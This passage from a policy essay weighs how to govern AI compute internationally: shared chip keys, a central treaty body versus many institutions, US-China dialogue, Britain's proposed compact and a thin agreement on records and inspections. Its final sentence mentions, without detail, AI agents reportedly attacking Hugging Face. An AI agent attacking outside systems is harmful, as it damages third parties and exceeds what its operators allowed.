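With their example values, *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement holds if *q* is below about 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much as keeping it, the agreement holds only if *q* is below 0.56, just above even odds. Nobody knows what values a government would assign, so we can't use the model to predict whether an agreement would last.

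But the model does show a danger in joint control. If a state secretly frees its chips from the rules, its rivals may need time to free theirs, which gives the cheat a longer lead and raises *q*. If the agreement only let states verify what chips are doing, the rivals could respond immediately. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification alone would probably be more stable than enforced rules, unless a brief violation could do catastrophic damage. This is a good reason to try shared verification first.

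### How close is it?

Some of the technology for joint control already exists. Nvidia's H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and runs only firmware with a valid signature. But in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari wrote that no prototype existed of a system requiring several parties to approve a training run. Ansari rated the idea "speculative", the lowest of four grades of readiness. Unanswered questions included how to choose the signatories and what to do when one doesn't respond.

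Ansari's main objection to remote shutdown is that many states would refuse to let one authority disable their chips. Requiring several jurisdictions to approve a shutdown could answer this objection, but Ansari found that nobody had worked out such an arrangement in detail. Aarne and Petrie's appendix partly describes one, but it explains how the approvers would vote more precisely than who they would be.

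The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress is considering, is much simpler. It would help the US government find chips it has already licensed, but it wouldn't give any other country a key.

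## Would a single global body do better?

Shared keys, registers and certificates all need somebody to decide who holds the keys, whose records count and which inspectors get access. Governments could give those decisions to one international organisation. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues used the history of trade, environmental and labour agreements to consider whether all AI governance should be centralised this way. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade highly centralised under the WTO and environmental governance spread across hundreds of overlapping treaties. They suggest large-scale computing hardware as one possible remit for a central body, but they didn't design a particular one.

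### What history suggests

The best argument for a central body is that it can make others take its rules seriously. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. By contrast, the UN's Internet Governance Forum can host discussions but has no mandate to negotiate agreements.

Taking part in a central body also costs less. With many forums, governments pay for several secretariats, file similar reports to each and send delegates around the world. Small states and civil-society groups drop out first. The forums also compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

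But central bodies take a long time to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties wasn't the only reason they took longer. Cihon and colleagues add two conditions that each slow talks on a new technology, both of which are true of compute: a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know much more than governments.

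A central body can also be brittle. One of their examples of capture is corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, though a later review found no evidence of wrongdoing. The WTO has since become a better example of brittleness, because one member, the United States, disabled its appeals body by blocking new judges. Many separate institutions would fail as badly only if they all failed at once, but that is more likely if they share experts and funders.

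A global body would also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has left twice since then. A compute treaty's coverage would depend on how many of the world's chips its members hold. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of the world's high-performance AI compute below 5%. So much of the rest is in the United States that a strict treaty joined by every other country would cover only about a quarter of the total.

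Other considerations could favour either a single body or many. A single body would give lobbyists one target, but having many forums favours whoever can afford to attend them all. A single body could also discourage forum shopping, though campaigners have sometimes used a new forum to escape a deadlocked one. It could coordinate policy better, but separate institutions sometimes manage to coordinate without one. The WTO, for example, grew out of an earlier tariff agreement and many smaller treaties, although this took decades.

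Cihon and colleagues conclude that the details of a central body matter more than whether one exists. A well-designed body with a coherent remit could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse because it would be hard to replace and would block better efforts. They also warn that the underlying problem may be rivalry between states, which a new institution can't remove.

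### A treaty body for compute

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a body like the IAEA for superintelligence that could inspect and restrict projects above a threshold of capability or compute.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Harrow Point would reach the draft's limit in about 14 hours. Owners of more than about 16 H100-class chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities, and governments would ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

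The argument for a single global body is strongest if one training run could do irreversible harm. Careful overseers in most countries would then help little, because a developer needs to find only one careless overseer. Rivals would also accept a limit more readily if the same inspectors checked all of them. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that better algorithms could make the agreement's limits ineffective.

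An earlier attempt to centralise control of a dangerous technology shows why states might not agree to a single global body. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activities, with no veto over punishments. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949. A Chinese government might see a compute treaty the same way if the treaty froze the race while the United States had most of the chips.

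The IAEA, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the body the Americans had proposed. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto any punishment. A compute agency built on that model could inspect the two leading AI powers only with their consent, and it couldn't punish either. It might still be useful for inspections, but it wouldn't be the single authority its supporters want.

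### Many institutions on purpose

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued that no single institution was likely to govern AI, and that governments should expect a "regime complex". This is a set of separate international arrangements that cover the same subject and have overlapping members. AI has too many uses, and governments want too many different things from it, for one organisation to handle everything.

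Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, think such a system is already forming. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, they used a language model to label themes in 327 documents from the African Union, the G20, the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC and the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, then checked the results by hand. All four bodies prioritized the same ten themes, including education, work and climate policy.

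Functional equivalence means that different rules can do the same job. To make AI decisions transparent, for example, APEC stresses the role of human officials who authorise them, while ASEAN wants people to be told when AI affects them. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that this kind of agreement is more durable than a negotiated deal because it doesn't depend on good relations between governments. If one forum is blocked, others can carry on.

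This is a good argument for many uses of AI, but the evidence has little bearing on compute. Official documents show what governments want to be seen to care about, not whether their policies work, and none of the ten themes covers data centre inspections or chip controls. Functional equivalence would let one country locate chips by timing their replies and another by sending inspectors, since both methods establish where the chips are. But if one country requires safety tests above 10²⁵ operations and another only above 10²⁶, their rules are not equivalent, because only the first would require tests for a training run between the two thresholds.

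Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a smaller group, a coalition of democracies that would build AI infrastructure together and share standards for transparency and incident reporting. Its members already trust one another, so they could start sooner than the whole world. But the coalition is also meant to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, so China would have good reason to doubt that the coalition's safety rules were neutral.

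### Central control as the danger

Another objection is that a body able to stop any training run in the world would be the most valuable one to capture. The programmer Jeremy Howard argued in 2023 that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power in the people who still had full access to them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that keeping advanced AI in a few hands creates single points of failure and leaves everyone else less able to defend themselves. They would put more effort into making society resilient to misuse.

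This objection is most convincing against a body that owns the chips or decides who gets them. A government that captured the body could cripple a rival's industry or exempt its own from the rules, and nobody outside would have the computing power to resist. Capturing such a body would also affect every country, rather than just one as with a national agency.

But a few companies and the US government already control much of the compute, so leaving it to existing owners and governments wouldn't prevent centralized control. The objection is a reason to separate the power to inspect from the power to allocate, so that a captured inspectorate could mislead people but couldn't take their chips. And if a single training run could be catastrophic, resilience would have to work the first time.

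### Could many weak bodies restrain a few strong firms?

Some critics have the opposite worry, that polycentric oversight would be too weak. Readers raised this in comments on a Cosmos Institute essay about Elinor Ostrom and AI. One wrote that hospitals, courts and insurers can govern how people use AI, but that compute, cloud access and the models themselves are "upstream" of them. A hospital can refuse to buy a diagnostic system, for example, but it can't do anything about the training run that produced the system, or about one whose product it will never see.

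Another commenter wrote that institutions resist power only "when the people inside them can survive refusal". A certification body that gets most of its income from three developers can't easily refuse one of them. If every body is in that position, adding more produces what the commenter called "distributed fawning".

This argument comes from blog comments, not research, but it fits what happened at the Great Barrier Reef and in the dispute over tracking chips. A global body wouldn't automatically solve the problem, because it would deal with the same few companies and need the consent of the governments that host them. Overseers have more power when they control something the developers need. The Dutch government can withstand the consequences of refusing an export licence because nobody else sells the machines. That favours placing several overseers where companies make, sell and rent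 chips, and giving each one money that the companies can't withdraw.

### What Washington and Beijing have written down

Every position except reliance on a coalition of democracies needs some rules that the United States and China both accept. The two governments have begun to talk but have put very little in writing.

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the delegations were mismatched, with the Americans sending technical experts and the Chinese sending political and foreign-policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel didn't survive the change of administration in Washington.

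Trump and Xi restarted the process in 2026. After Trump visited China in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards when he visited Washington in September, while Trump resisted curbs.

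Both governments published what they had agreed in September. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version beside the Chinese one, and the two are almost identical. But the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

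Neither text mentions compute, thresholds or inspections. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel is still worth having because, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency happens.

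Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails, but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

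The most specific claim came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act alone in "major military actions". Those are very different rules, since most military decisions aren't major. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) says neither side has explained how it would work.

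Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies. Brookings lists how the dialogue relates to chip controls among the questions the two governments still have to settle, and this question may be the hardest one for an agreement on compute.

### Britain's proposal

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes both powers, in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, began promoting a global AI agreement in September, presenting Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives its four guardrails:

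- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first of the four implies that somebody can stop a system, but doesn't identify who. The second and third concern the power to observe. None of the four mentions compute. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, and those standards may make the idea more concrete.

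The compact has no agreed text yet. G20 members decide by consensus and their declarations aren't binding, so any agreement is likely to be broad. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Britain will therefore be asking others to accept standards that it hasn't yet put into a dedicated law.

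| Occasion | Both sides published | One side published | An official only said |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | The White House: both will say "super intelligence" | |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No text on military AI | China: AI should stay under human control | Trump: joint guardrails. Bessent: humans in military decisions |
| Manchester Compact | No agreed text | Britain: four guardrails | |

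### Can rivals share rules?

No court can make the United States and China follow the general rules that polycentric theory requires, but the Cold War shows that enemies can agree on narrow rules without one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they limited their missile defences and created a joint commission to deal with complaints. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, each let the other's inspectors into its missile bases.

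These agreements worked because each side could check on the other and withdraw if it was cheated. The commission couldn't order either side to do anything. In 1983 the Americans discovered that the Soviets were building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and complained that it broke the 1972 treaty. The Soviets denied this for six years, then admitted it and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States eventually withdrew from both treaties, in 2002 and 2019.

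AI compute is harder to govern than nuclear arms in several ways. A satellite could photograph the Krasnoyarsk radar, but it can't show what a data centre is training. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable arsenals, whereas the United States has far more AI compute than China. The superpowers took 24 years to get from a hotline to inspections of missile bases, and a dispute that takes even six years to resolve would outlast several generations of AI models. Rules between the United States and China are possible, but they would probably have to be few, easy to check and useful to both sides even while they compete.

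### A thin common agreement

If rivals can agree on only a few rules, a global agreement could cover just those, setting common terms for definitions, records and inspection. National and regional overseers would work under that agreement and handle the rest.

| Level | What it decides | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common agreement | What counts as a covered chip, run or incident, how to keep records, and minimum standards for inspection | Approve, stop or fine anyone |
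| Regional bodies | Inspections in several countries, and repeat inspections | Set a country's thresholds |
| National bodies | Thresholds, permits, shutdowns and penalties | Change the shared definitions alone |

Several parts of this have support from people who might not accept all of it. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of policy experts and officials about how to connect different countries' AI rules. Participants wanted common terms, benchmarks and testing procedures so that countries could recognise one another's checks. One participant said that technical systems need to exchange data, while laws only need to be compatible. Two countries could use the same format for counting chips while setting different limits.

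A common format for records would save a lot of negotiation. If 12 countries had to agree in pairs on how to read each other's records, they would need 66 separate agreements, instead of one agreement on a shared format. A small country could join by keeping good records, without sending experts to a dozen forums.

The thin agreement also avoids having to choose between wide membership and strict rules. China and the United States could both join, while a group of members also required safety tests before large runs. Participants in the meeting described by Tanner and colleagues warned that harmonised rules tend to sink to the lowest common denominator. Under this agreement, the shared rules would set only a minimum for records and inspections, and any member could demand more on its own territory.

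Regional inspectorates could carry out most inspections, as Euratom and the Argentine-Brazilian agency do for nuclear material. If Harrow Point's electricity use doubled while its reported chip count stayed the same, a rival government could ask for a repeat inspection. The regional body would have, say, ten days to send a team that included someone from outside the region. Its members would share their measurements but write separate conclusions. If the host country refused the inspection, the common body would publish the refusal, and governments that control chips or markets could decide how to respond.

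Because the common body couldn't stop a run or allocate chips, it would be less worth capturing than MIRI's coalition or a nuclear-style agency, but companies could still gain a good deal by influencing its definitions. A developer might use 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model on text and another 4 × 10²⁴ to improve it through reinforcement learning. If the definition of a training run includes both stages, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold. If it includes only the first, the total is below the threshold and the developer avoids the obligations attached to it. A company could get the narrower definition by influencing a technical committee that the public has never heard of. Some of the participants Tanner and colleagues describe already think it is hard for civil-society groups and small organisations to take part in the International Organization for Standardization.

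Members could protect themselves by recording the raw figures for each stage as well as the total. A captured definition would then change which runs were covered, but the runs it excluded would still be on record. The same rule would help with deadlock, because a government that rejected a new definition could keep using the old one, provided it reported figures under both.

The more serious weakness is enforcement. If a government knowingly allowed a dangerous run, inspections under the agreement could expose it, or its refusal of an inspection could be made public, but the other members would have to apply any pressure themselves. As with certification, they could put much more pressure on a country that imports its chips than on the United States or China. Supporters of a treaty body would call this inadequate, and they would be right if one run could cause a catastrophe before anyone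 reacted. But a treaty body also needs American and Chinese consent, and both countries would have to agree to much more.

Another risk is that governments would sign the thin agreement and go no further. Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring separate institutions for three things: whether their rules conflict, whether they take steps to complement one another, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. Members could apply this to compute by publishing how often two overseers gave contradictory orders, how many inspections they shared, and how long a newly discovered gap stayed open. Bad results would be a reason to give the common body more power.

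The United States and China could start by defining "incident", since they have already agreed to a channel for incidents but have not published a definition. Tanner and colleagues record a suggestion to distinguish near misses from failures. The two governments would also have to decide whether to count attacks like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July. Both companies were American, but the agents might as easily have attacked a Chinese one.
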